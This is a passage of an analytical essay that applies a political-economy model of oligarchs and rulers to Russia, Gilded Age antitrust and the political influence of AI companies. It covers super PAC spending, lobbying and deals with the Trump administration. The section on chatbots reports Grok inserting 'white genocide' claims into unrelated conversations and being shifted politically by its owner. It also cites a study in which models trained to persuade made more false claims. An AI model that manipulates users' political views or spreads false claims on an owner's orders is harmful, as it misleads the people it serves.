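Each owner earns more by preying, whatever the other does, so both prey and earn 1.0 each. If both produced, they would earn 1.6 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A ruler could stop the owners from preying on each other by making predation too expensive. A weak ruler, whom either owner can remove without the other's help, will not do this. If he protected property, an owner could remove him, prey on the other owner and earn 2.6 instead of 1.6. To stay in office, he would have to pay each owner the difference, which would cost him more than he could gain. So he allows predation and charges each owner a small sum, which they pay to avoid the cost of replacing him.

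A strong ruler can stop the predation because removing him takes both owners, but he needs the support of only one of them. He leaves that owner no worse off than without him and takes everything from the other. When an owner has the upper hand in the bargaining instead, that owner leaves the ruler and the other owner with nothing. Either way, one owner loses out in every round, so a rival with influence over a strong ruler is as dangerous as the ruler.

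Owners weigh this risk against the gain from secure property. Let p be what each earns when both produce, r what each earns when both prey, and c the ruler's cost of protecting property. The total gain in each round is then D = 2p − 2r − c. Let a be the owners' bargaining share, meaning the probability that one of them makes the final offer instead of the ruler. K is what each owner pays to replace a ruler, and d is the value today of one unit received in the next round. The owners choose a strong ruler if D is at least

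((1 − a) / a) × [r − K × d(1 − d) / (1 − d(1 − a))]

and a weak one if it is lower. The formula holds when D is positive but no greater than the extra amount an owner earns by preying alone, which is 1.6 in the table.

Suppose r = 1, p = 1.6 and c = 0.2, which makes D 1.0, and suppose d = 0.9 and K = 0.5. If owners and ruler are equally likely to make the final offer, a is 0.5 and the threshold is about 0.92, so the owners choose a strong ruler. If a is 0.4, the threshold rises to about 1.35 and the owners choose a weak ruler. The next table gives the value of all future rounds to each of them, calculated from Guriev and Sonin's equations.

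| | Strong ruler, a = 0.5 | Weak ruler, a = 0.5 | Strong ruler, a = 0.4 | Weak ruler, a = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each owner | 9.85 | 9.71 | 8.71 | 9.41 |
| Ruler | 10.29 | 0.58 | 12.59 | 1.17 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 30 | 20 |

A strong ruler always raises the total by half, but he keeps nearly all of the increase. Even when the owners prefer him, together they gain only about 0.3 of the additional 10. If they lose even a little bargaining power, they choose continued predation, although predation wastes a third of what they could produce.

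### Why owners can't get rid of a strong ruler

Owners may also lose bargaining power after they choose, for instance because the ruler becomes popular. Suppose they accept a strong ruler when a is 0.5, and a then falls to 0.4. Each owner would now gain about 0.2 by removing him, even after paying the replacement cost. But removal takes both of them, and they still can't cooperate, which is why they wanted a strong ruler. The ruler expects to keep 12.59, so he can easily offer one owner more than 0.2 to stay loyal.

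Owners who foresee this will hesitate to choose a strong ruler while the future is uncertain. Suppose a is 0.5, and D has a 40 per cent chance of settling permanently at 0.5 and a 60 per cent chance of settling permanently at 1.5. Its average of 1.1 is above the threshold. If the owners start with a weak ruler, there is a 60 per cent chance that they will pay 0.5 to replace him, an average cost of 0.30. If they start with a strong one, there is a 40 per cent chance that they will be stuck with him at a loss of about 1.05, an average cost of 0.42. They therefore do better to start with the weak ruler and wait to see where D settles.

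Having more owners reduces the risk a strong ruler poses to each of them, provided that a small number of them can remove him. If any two of five owners can do so, he can rob only one at a time, so each owner's risk is one in five, compared with one in two when there are only two owners. If removal takes four of the five, he can rob three, and each owner's risk rises to three in five. This version of the model assumes that owners can't organise against him, which is less plausible for five people who know each other than for fifty.

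### Putin's bargain with the Russian owners

Guriev and Sonin illustrate their model mainly with Vladimir Putin's Russia. The details of the case show which parts of the model are realistic, but the case isn't an independent test because they wrote the model after the events.

In the 1990s, Russian owners first enriched themselves at the expense of the state and outside shareholders. They built their own means of protecting property, Sonin recalls in Project Syndicate, and didn't campaign for better courts or police. Once they had consolidated their companies, they had more to gain from order, and most supported Putin's presidential campaign.

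Putin began by frightening the oligarchs. In the spring and summer of 2000, investigators pursued the media owner Vladimir Gusinsky, raided subsidiaries of an oil company and challenged the privatisation of the metals company Norilsk Nickel. *Putin and the ‘Oligarchs’* (Tompson 2005) describes how Putin then intervened in one case after another as the owner's protector. The owners learned that they were vulnerable and that he could withdraw his protection.

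The businessmen themselves requested the meeting that followed on 28 July, according to Lambroschini (2000). Twenty-one of them attended. Guriev and Rachinsky (2005), in *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism*, summarise the bargain as a promise by Putin to respect the owners' property and not reopen the privatisations if they paid their taxes and did not use their political power against him. A week later, 57 per cent of Russians had heard of it.

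Nobody wrote the terms down, and Tompson doubts that anyone can say exactly what either side promised. He argues that neither side could make a believable commitment, because both had reasons to cheat and no Russian institution could make the state keep its word. As Putin grew stronger, it became more obvious that nobody could hold him to the agreement.

Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the main owner of the oil company Yukos, openly criticised corruption in Putin's administration and supported opposition parties and independent media. The authorities arrested him in 2003 and later froze and auctioned the company's assets. Most of them went to the state-controlled oil company Rosneft, according to Edel's *Why America's Oligarchs May Regret Their Obedience*. By the time Guriev and Rachinsky wrote, Yukos shares had lost about 80 per cent of their value, although oil prices were at a record high.

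Guriev and Sonin would expect the other owners' passivity. Even the strongest supporters of Yukos avoided attacking Putin, because they hoped he would step in to save the company. Some evidence also suggests that owners turned from predation to production. In 2002 the oligarchs' firms increased their productivity about 8 percentage points faster than other private Russian firms, after showing no significant advantage in earlier years. But this is one year's data, and political connections may explain part of the difference.

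The Yukos case differs from the model in two ways. In the model, the ruler chooses his victim at random and shares the proceeds with another private owner. Putin first attacked men who owned television stations or funded the opposition, and a state company got most of Yukos. Because the targets weren't random, an owner could reduce his risk by obeying, which makes the Russian bargain closer to state discipline than to simple robbery. Putin also had support that didn't come from owners. Guriev and Rachinsky explain that his threats were credible because the typical voter wanted the state to take the oligarchs' property.

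Obeying the Kremlin cost owners money, but it could also bring them financial help. Owners each gave $10 million in supposedly voluntary donations to renovate a palace near St Petersburg. The renovation cost $300 million in total, although a private firm had offered to do the work for $56 million. In 2007 the aluminium magnate Oleg Deripaska told the Financial Times that he would give up his company if the state asked. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Billionaires Face a Dilemma* (2026) points out that the Kremlin bailed him out in the crisis two years later.

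Since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the state has reopened the privatisations that Putin promised to leave alone. Dozens of business leaders told him in 2023 that the number of nationalisations was frightening, according to anonymous sources cited in The Moscow Times' *Business Leaders Voice Alarm to Putin Over ‘Frightening’ Nationalizations* (2023). Officials tried to reassure them, but by the end of 2024 the state had nationalised private companies worth more than $15 billion. Prokopenko concludes in *What’s Driving Russia’s Biggest Property Redistribution in Thirty Years?* (2024) that property now depends on personal approval instead of law.

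### Antitrust after the Gilded Age

Guriev and Sonin see similarities between Russia and the United States after the Gilded Age, when the Progressive movement came to power and introduced tough laws against monopolies. Guriev and Rachinsky go further and call the destruction of Yukos "political antitrust". They take the term from the economists Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales, and it means policy that stops large owners from using political influence against competitors.

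The campaigns did begin in similar ways. The Sherman Act of 1890 banned monopolies and conspiracies to restrain trade, but for a decade presidents seldom used it against the largest companies. In 1902 Theodore Roosevelt's administration sued Northern Securities, a railway company organised by the banker J. P. Morgan and others. Morgan reportedly went to the White House and suggested that his lawyer and the attorney general settle the matter between them. Roosevelt refused, and the Supreme Court ruled against the company in 1904. Roosevelt's administration sued Standard Oil in 1906, although the company's executives had reportedly given $100,000 to his election campaign.

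The outcomes were very different from Khodorkovsky's. The government had to prove its case against Standard Oil in court, which took until 1911. John D. Rockefeller lost his monopoly but grew richer. The ruler in Guriev and Sonin's model can protect property or take it, but cannot break up an owner's power while leaving him his wealth.

American owners made private bargains with presidents too, but those bargains did not last. During the financial panic of 1907, Roosevelt let U.S. Steel know that he would not oppose its purchase of a competitor. That assurance ended with the election of his successor, William Howard Taft, who sued to break up the company in 1911 and cited the purchase. U.S. Steel kept its property because the Supreme Court ruled in its favor in 1920.

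Similar restraint may be harder to achieve today. In *Meet the New Bosses, Worse Than the Old Bosses*, Krugman compares the five richest Americans of 1918 with the fifteen richest of 2025, to allow for population growth. He finds the modern group wealthier relative to the economy and thinks most of the old checks on their influence have gone. But the Progressives also faced owners who had successfully resisted regulation for decades, so the owners' initial strength didn't determine the result.

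### Whether American owners are stronger than Russian ones

The political scientist Szakonyi (2024), in *America's Oligarchs Could Be Even More Powerful Than Russia's*, argues that American owners have more popular support and better reputations than Russian owners had under Boris Yeltsin. The Russian public resented the cheap sales of state property, whereas many Americans admire technology founders. Szakonyi adds in *The Moscow Times* that the American owners' control of new media helps hide how much some of them owe to government contracts and subsidies.

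In a 2025 Michigan Public interview, *What Americans can learn from the story of Russia's oligarchs*, David Hoffman, who covered Russia as a journalist in the 1990s, agrees that American business leaders generally built their own companies. That should make their companies harder to seize, as long as the owners stay popular.

Szakonyi wrote before Donald Trump's second term began, and popularity can fade. Even in California, 47 per cent of voters supported the billionaire tax in 2026. This suggests that building a company does not protect an owner from every popular demand, though supporting the tax is far from supporting confiscation.

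Christopher Hartwell and Tricia Olsen are more pessimistic about the owners' future. In their 2026 Foreign Affairs article *The Disposable Oligarchs* (summarised by Hartwell's university, ZHAW), they argue that rich people who support authoritarian leaders strengthen powers that those leaders can later use against them. Besides Russia, they cite Saudi Arabia and Turkey, where governments have detained owners, fined them or forced them to sell. The examples are all countries where rulers turned on owners, so they show that this can happen but not how often it does.

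Szakonyi could be right about how strong the owners are now, and Hartwell and Olsen could be right about where that strength leads. Russian owners looked very powerful in 1996, yet by 2003 they could not protect the richest of them. Attendance at inaugurations is also an uncertain guide to businesspeople's influence. The Moscow Times (2025) contrasts their attendance at Putin's ceremony in 2024 with their attendance at Trump's in 2025, and treats the difference as evidence that the Russians have lost influence. But an owner may also attend because he fears the consequences of staying away.

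### How far the model fits AI companies

AI companies can prey on each other by lobbying for rules that a competitor can't meet, or by asking officials to cancel a competitor's contract. But most of their rivalry is ordinary competition, which lowers prices and improves products. They also have financial reasons for restraint. Google and SpaceX, for example, would lose money if Anthropic failed, because Google owns part of it and SpaceX rents it computing capacity. AI owners therefore have much less need for a ruler to protect them from one another than Russian owners had in the 1990s.

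The prisoner's dilemma may describe AI companies' race to develop models better than it describes their property. Each company may gain by releasing a model before testing it properly, whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer to go more slowly. A government could enforce a common pace, but only if it had the power to stop a company that broke the rules. A leader with that power could also use it to delay a company he disliked and help its competitors. Owners in Guriev and Sonin's model face the same problem when they choose a strong ruler.

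The model fits least well where courts are reliable. Guriev and Sonin assume that nobody outside the bargain can enforce it, and American courts regularly enforce contracts and property rights against the government. But courts don't guarantee favours that officials are free to grant or refuse. In the earlier example, permits and government contracts made up $100 billion of a company's $1,000 billion value. A leader could transfer some of that $100 billion to a competitor and gain the competitor's support, as Guriev and Sonin describe, without taking any of the other $900 billion.

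Good courts may even make owners careless. Owners who expect to lose at most a tenth of their wealth have less reason to fear a strong leader than the Russian oligarchs had. But that estimate depends on the courts staying independent, and a leader the owners help to power may weaken the courts. Edel notes that neither the courts nor parliament resisted Putin's early prosecutions.

A ruler also gains less by seizing an AI company than by seizing an oil company, because a laboratory soon falls behind if its researchers leave. Park Chung-hee, who took power in South Korea in 1961, may therefore be a better guide than Putin. He had leading businessmen arrested and made them promise to give away much of their wealth, but Guriev and Rachinsky report that none lost a serious part of it. He later gave subsidised loans mainly to companies that succeeded in export markets. A government that wants frontier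 AI could similarly threaten all the owners of AI companies and reward those whose companies produce it.

Elections change the model most. AI owners cannot remove an American president, even together, so he is stronger than the strong ruler in Guriev and Sonin's model. Guriev and Sonin also discuss a ruler whom no group of owners can overthrow, and they treat having such a ruler as equivalent to a transition to democracy. Owners might accept him if they had long-term projects to protect and some assurance that he would not take everything or would eventually leave office. AI companies with years of data-centre construction ahead meet the first condition, and the two-term limit on presidents helps with the second.

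An election can also remove a leader without any agreement among the owners, so he can't keep office just by rewarding one of them for loyalty. This protection depends on elections remaining free and term limits being enforced, and Putin found ways around Russia's term limits. Elections also carry a risk for owners, because voters may replace a leader with one who is harder on all of them.

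## How AI money is turned into political influence

AI owners can spend money to influence who sits in Congress, though they can't remove a president. They spent heavily on the 2026 midterms, but many of the candidates they backed lost. Election spending is one of four ways owners turn money into influence.

| Channel | What the owner pays for | Who receives it | What would show that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
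| Election spending | Advertisements, texts and mail for or against a candidate | Candidates, indirectly | A win that was unlikely without the money, or a changed vote on AI policy |
| Lobbying | Meetings, research and suggested wording for laws | Legislators and officials | A change in a bill that the owner asked for |
| Appointments | Donations and connections that help an ally into office | The ally | A decision that another official would not have made |
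| Media and platforms | Control over what people read or see | The audience | A change in content on the owner's orders, followed by a change in opinion |

### The two networks and Meta's committees

Two rival networks of super PACs did most of the spending on AI policy. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but a nonprofit that gives it money can usually keep its own donors secret.

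Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws. According to its Federal Election Commission filing, it received $50.3 million in 2025 and had $39.3 million left at the end of the year. Its total receipts later reached $80.8 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page of an online spending tracker. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million together. These four people supplied about 93 per cent of the money.

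Public First wants stronger safeguards. Its parent nonprofit, Public First Action, says it had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million early in the year, and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later reported that the company had given half of the $80 million. But Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had barred the nonprofit from using the original $20 million to influence federal elections.

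The restriction may matter less than it appears to. Tax rules generally require such a nonprofit to keep its spending on candidates below half of its total. Each dollar it spends on educating the public therefore lets it spend almost another dollar, from other donors, on campaigns. Anthropic's staff also gave directly to Public First's super PACs. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists about $3.2 million in donations from staff, including $1 million from Dario Amodei.

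Meta has its own committees, which concentrate on state politics. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reported that one of the company's aims was to counter state regulation of AI. By June 2026 Meta had spent only $1.9 million, in Texas and Illinois, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an unsigned tracker. Two other committees held $65 million and were dormant, though money in reserve can still make a state legislator cautious.

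| Network | Money raised | Money spent | Candidates who won seats in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $80.8 million | $37.3 million directly for or against candidates; at least $54 million in total | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled |
| Public First | $80 million by June, by its own account | $23.3 million directly for or against candidates by late October; more than $63 million by its own account | 10 of 17 |
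| Meta | $65 million in the two dormant committees | $1.9 million by June | None, as it worked in state races |

The larger spending totals and the election results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The totals probably include issue advertising and other costs that FEC records of direct campaign spending omit.

These networks account for only part of what AI owners spent. Elon Musk gave more than $445 million, nearly four times the two networks' combined total, including $205 million on a failed attempt to elect a Republican senator in Texas, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans. Less than half of that went to Leading the Future. Owners have many political interests besides AI, so it would be wrong to count all of this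 money as an attempt to shape AI law.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

The most expensive contest over AI was the June primary for a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. One candidate, state assemblyman Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law that sets safety requirements for developers of advanced models. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him.

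Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who promised to pursue the same regulation and told the AI companies he would not take his cues from either of them. So Leading the Future helped to defeat an opponent without weakening the policy it opposed. It may not have decided the race. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, noted that Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Bores had been well behind when Leading the Future made him its first target, and Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought the attack had boosted his campaign.

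Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. If he is right, $8 million is cheap if it persuades dozens of legislators not to write a bill like the RAISE Act. But the campaign also angered OpenAI's employees, and Brockman later withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. If he did so because of their anger, the campaign cost Leading the Future a donation about three times as large as what it had spent on the race.

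### Why a win rate can't measure influence

Leading the Future's candidates won 85 per cent of their races, but that win rate alone doesn't show that its money changed any results. If a network backs 40 candidates who each have a 98 per cent chance of winning and eight who each have an even chance, it can expect about 43 of the 48 to win, or 90 per cent, even if its money makes no difference.

By late October, only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Leading the Future's largest late expenditure supported Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, which Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Estimates of the amount range from $4.1 million to $5.2 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

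Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which claimed a success rate of about 92 per cent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's money went to losing campaigns.

A poor record in close races doesn't prove that the money had no effect, since the candidates might have lost by more without it. A safe incumbent may still vote differently to keep a donor's goodwill. To measure that influence, researchers would have to compare legislators' behavior before and after the spending, and compare it with that of similar legislators who received nothing.

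Early signs of whether this money buys political influence are mixed. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then backed state AI regulation that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. Jimmy Panetta of California, whom the network spent nearly $600,000 supporting, takes a position closer to its own. His statement alone doesn't show whether he changed his mind or the network chose him because he already agreed.

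### What the Democratic victory shows

In the midterms, money could not protect politicians close to the AI industry from a strong national swing. This counts against the claim in *The Tech Oligarchs Have Captured Washington* (Dulani, 2026) that the people with the most political power are in Silicon Valley. The industry's owners had got much of what they wanted for two years, but now had to expect subpoenas from Democratic-controlled committees.

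It is less clear how much AI contributed to the swing. In exit polls, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their decision, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. But voters often say an issue matters when an interviewer names it. Earlier in the year, AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in a survey that Rogelberg cites. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters were also angry about living costs and the war in Iran.

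Ballot measures are better evidence because they separate the issue from parties and candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on them. But these votes were as much about noise, land and electricity bills as about AI, and places where people wanted a data centre had less reason to hold a vote.

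Public First's results were also mixed. Its successful candidates included Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws, but its Republican arm backed several losers, as UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* recounts. Like its rival, Public First did better where the national swing favoured it.

### Lobbying and the attempt to bar state AI laws

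Lobbying costs much less than elections. Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. Kimelman (2026) reported in *Tech Giants are Spending more than Ever to Shape California Politics* that technology companies involved in AI and cryptocurrency spent $39 million to influence policy in California alone in 2025.

Changes to a bill can show the effect of lobbying more directly than an election result. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After AI companies and investors objected, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that cut the maximums to $1 million and $3 million. The industry's objections may not have been the only reason for the cuts, but the industry gained more from them than from Bores's defeat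 six months later.

In Congress, the industry's main goal was to stop the states from regulating AI. Supporters put a ban on state AI laws in a budget bill because it would need only a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. In May 2025 the House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214, with a ten-year ban on enforcing most state and local AI laws. Senators tried to save the ban by linking it to federal funding and then by shortening it to five years, but the compromise collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

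That vote makes the opposition look larger than it was, because even Ted Cruz, the ban's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once he knew it would fail. Still, governors and state legislators of both parties and child-safety groups had campaigned against it. The industry had the president's support but could not get even a weaker version passed.

The defeat tested lobbying and access rather than Leading the Future's election spending, because the group started the following month. Later attempts were a better test of its spending. Republican leaders considered adding a bar to the annual defence bill but left it out in December 2025, and Trump turned to an executive order. Congressional leaders were trying again in June 2026, according to *New Website Tracks AI Dark Money Campaign Spending* (2026), a press release from Demand Progress, which opposes the bar. The two networks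 were still fighting over the question after the midterms.

State politicians could also resist. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. He defied the White House for months and still won his race for the state Senate in June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

The AI industry has the most influence in Washington when it wants Congress to do nothing, because of the Senate's 60-vote rule. The rule helps AI owners block federal safety regulation, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election. But a federal bar on state laws would also need 60 votes unless it could go into a budget bill, and the state laws remain in force until such a bar passes.

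### Legislators who belong to an owner's circle

Ukrainian oligarchs influenced legislation more reliably through loyalists in parliament than by paying for campaigns. Nitsova studied the two parliaments that sat from 2014 until Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. She identified loyalists by their family ties to oligarchs and by the positions they shared with them in businesses, nonprofits and party offices, then checked these links in interviews with politicians, journalists and others in Kyiv.

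More than a fifth of the members in each parliament were oligarchs or had direct or indirect ties to one. The ties formed separate clusters around competing oligarchs. About 77 per cent of the members elected in 2019 were new to parliament, but the network kept much the same structure because oligarchs had brought in new loyalists.

Nitsova then examined votes on corruption, public procurement and competition, controlling for other predictors of how members vote. Oligarchs and their loyalists were less likely than other members to support reforms in these areas and more likely to support reversing them. The study can't fully determine whether loyalists voted this way out of loyalty or because oligarchs promote people who already share their views, but the oligarchs get the votes in either case.

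Donors to American super PACs have no such assurance, as the Donalds case showed. Some American legislators have personal ties to AI owners, but ties on this scale are harder to find. Leading the Future supported Chris Gober, a Texas candidate who had worked with Musk on Musk's super PAC.

Appointments come closer to the Ukrainian pattern. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's adviser on AI and pushed to stop state regulation. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies complained to Weigel that Trump's main adviser represented Big Tech. Sacks didn't need a donor's instructions to favour light regulation, which makes such an appointment valuable to an industry. It also makes influence hard to prove, because Trump may have chosen him for views they already shared. Sacks did not give every company what it wanted, and he refused a federal bailout.

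### Chatbots and platforms as media assets

Media ownership helped Ukrainian oligarchs protect their fortunes, and some AI owners also own media. The Washington Post is a clear case of an owner changing political content, because its owner, Jeff Bezos, announced the change publicly. In February 2025 he said its opinion pages would defend "personal liberties and free markets" and leave opposing views to others. The opinion editor resigned.

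A chatbot's owner can alter its answers to millions of people at once by changing its training or the hidden instructions it receives. Each person sees only their own conversation, so outsiders may not notice the change.

Experiments show that chatbots can persuade people. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Additional training increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27 per cent. The more persuasive versions also tended to make more false claims. However, the models had been told to persuade, and participants had agreed to talk about politics. Owners could use this ability, but the study provides no evidence that any of them has.

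The best evidence of owners changing a chatbot's politics concerns xAI's Grok. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions and did not say who had made it. Musk's role is clearer that summer, when he publicly criticised some of Grok's answers and promised to fix them. For *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025), the New York Times put the same political questions to successive versions of Grok and found that by July the answers to more than half had moved to the right. The test did not measure how the answers affected the people who read them.

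*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), by Germain Gauthier and colleagues, reports a seven-week experiment in 2023 on Musk's social platform. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a chronological feed or one chosen by the platform's algorithm. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several questions, while those who switched away from it did not become less conservative. The experiment shows that a platform Musk controls changed users' opinions, but not that he designed the algorithm to do so.

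People can also suspect a platform's owners of political interference without enough evidence to confirm it. Soon after investors including Oracle took over TikTok's American business in January 2026, users complained that the app was suppressing political videos. TikTok blamed a power failure at a data centre. Outsiders could not easily tell who was right without access to the company's systems.

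### Whether rivalry among owners weakens capture

The two AI networks opposed each other in Illinois as well as New York. Fortune (2026) reports that Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent more than $1 million to help Jesse Jackson Jr. return to Congress, and Public First's Democratic arm spent about $1 million against him. Jackson lost to Donna Miller, a county commissioner.

Nitsova argues that politicians break promises more easily when oligarchs compete to fund them, which suggests that such rivalry weakens each owner's influence over them. A politician may also owe favours to several owners at once and serve none of them consistently. A legislator who angers Leading the Future can now hope for help from Public First, and so has less reason to fear the first network's money.

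But rivalry between owners restrains them only on questions where they disagree. Both networks promote AI and get most of their money from people who profit from it, so neither is likely to finance a candidate who wants to stop building frontier models. Critics suspect that Anthropic favours rules that would benefit its own business. If they are right, the networks are partly fighting over which companies the rules should favour.

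Owners also disagree about taxes, but less than it may seem. Amodei has urged billionaires to support higher taxes on AI wealth because otherwise they will get "a bad version designed by a mob", according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*. Bezos would rather abolish federal income tax for the lower-earning half of the population, and Musk wants the government to send people large payments. All three proposals respond to public anger about inequality, and each would give owners a say in how far the response goes.

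## Deals between AI leaders and the second Trump administration

Owners can also deal with the president without waiting for Congress. Since January 2025, AI companies and their founders have offered Donald Trump money, investment pledges and public support. His administration has given them export licences, faster permits and light regulation.

The table lists the main exchanges. A link counts as documented if an official text or a party to the deal connects the two sides, alleged if critics or reporters do, and inferred if only timing or shared interests suggest it.

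| Exchange | Date | What companies or owners gave | What they received | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inauguration | Winter 2024–25 | $1 million each from several companies and from Sam Altman | Access to the president | Inferred |
| Lawsuit settlements | January to September 2025 | About $60 million from Meta, X and YouTube | An end to Trump's private lawsuits | Documented for the lawsuits, inferred for policy |
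| Stargate | 21 January 2025 | A plan to invest up to $500 billion | A White House launch and promised help with power | Documented |
| Gulf data centres | From May 2025 | Gulf investment in the United States | Licences for American chips | Documented for investment, alleged for cryptocurrency deals |
| H20 and MI308 chips | August 2025 | A promised 15 per cent of Chinese sales | Export licences | Documented |
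| Intel | 22 August 2025 | A 9.9 per cent stake | $8.9 billion in federal money | Documented |
| White House ballroom | Autumn 2025 | Donations, mostly of unknown size | No official benefit | Alleged |
| Order against state AI laws | 11 December 2025 | Lobbying and political support | Federal pressure on states | Inferred |
| H200 chips | From December 2025 | A 25 per cent tariff | Export licences | Documented |
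| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Voluntary safety commitments | No binding rules for the time being | Inferred |
| Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia | 23 November 2026 | No known payment | Trump's intervention with the board | Documented for the intervention |

### Donations, settlements and pledges

Trump's inaugural committee raised about $239 million, more than twice the previous record. Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million, as did Altman personally. These sums are too small to explain a major policy. Meta earned about $62 billion in profit in 2024. A company also gains little advantage from a gift that most of its rivals make too, though one that gave nothing might have stood out.

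Meta had a particular reason to be cautious because Trump, in a 2024 book, had threatened Mark Zuckerberg with life in prison if he interfered in the election. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme. When a reporter asked Trump whether his threats had caused the change, he said "Probably." Later that month Meta paid $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the 2021 suspension of his accounts. X paid about $10 million to settle a similar suit, although a judge had dismissed it in 2022.

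Google's YouTube settled for $24.5 million in September 2025, of which $22 million went to a nonprofit raising money for Trump's new White House ballroom. The White House's list of ballroom donors, published without amounts, also included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Palantir. Nvidia was not on the list, although Huang said it had contributed. Democratic senators have asked whether donors expected favours, while the White House says the gifts save taxpayers money.

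Stargate was a much larger promise. The day after the inauguration, Altman, SoftBank's Masayoshi Son and Oracle's Larry Ellison joined Trump to announce up to $500 billion of spending on American data centres over four years. Trump promised to use emergency powers to help the data centres get electricity. He can't take credit for the whole investment, because building at the first site, in Texas, had begun before he took office. Elon Musk, a competitor who was then one of Trump's closest advisers and his largest donor, claimed that the partners didn't have the money, but he failed to turn Trump against the project.

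Investment pledges cost little if a company already plans to spend the money. At a White House dinner in September 2025, Zuckerberg said that Meta would invest at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028. A microphone then picked up him telling Trump that he "wasn't sure what number you wanted to go with". Smaller pledges go to the administration's projects. The White House's *Major Organizations Commit to Supporting AI Education* (2025) lists a pledge of $25 million from Nvidia over five years for AI training in schools. AI developers have also promised $2.4 billion of computing to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science, according to the Townhall opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026).

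### Chips for the Gulf

In May 2025 the administration dropped the Biden-era rule on model weights, which would also have limited exports of AI chips to most countries. The same week, Trump visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) with technology executives. Nvidia agreed to supply 18,000 advanced chips to Humain, a Saudi state-owned company. The American and Emirati governments announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI and its partners plan a one-gigawatt data centre called Stargate UAE.

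In return, the UAE made a documented promise to finance American data centres at least as large as its own. The licences did not come until November 2025, when the Commerce Department allowed Humain and the Emirati company G42 to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips.

The allegations concern World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company partly owned by the Trump family. An Emirati fund chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who also chairs G42, used $2 billion of World Liberty's digital currency to invest in a cryptocurrency exchange. The New York Times examined that deal and the chip agreement in September 2025, but found no proof that one was a condition of the other. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that a company backed by Tahnoon had agreed, days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty for $500 million.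 If these payments helped to secure the licences, OpenAI and Nvidia would have benefited, but the payments came from a foreign buyer.

The administration says it wants other countries to build on American rather than Chinese technology. The UAE and Qatar have since joined a declaration against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). This is consistent with the administration's explanation, but a shared interest in security doesn't rule out a private bargain.

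### The government's share of chip sales to China

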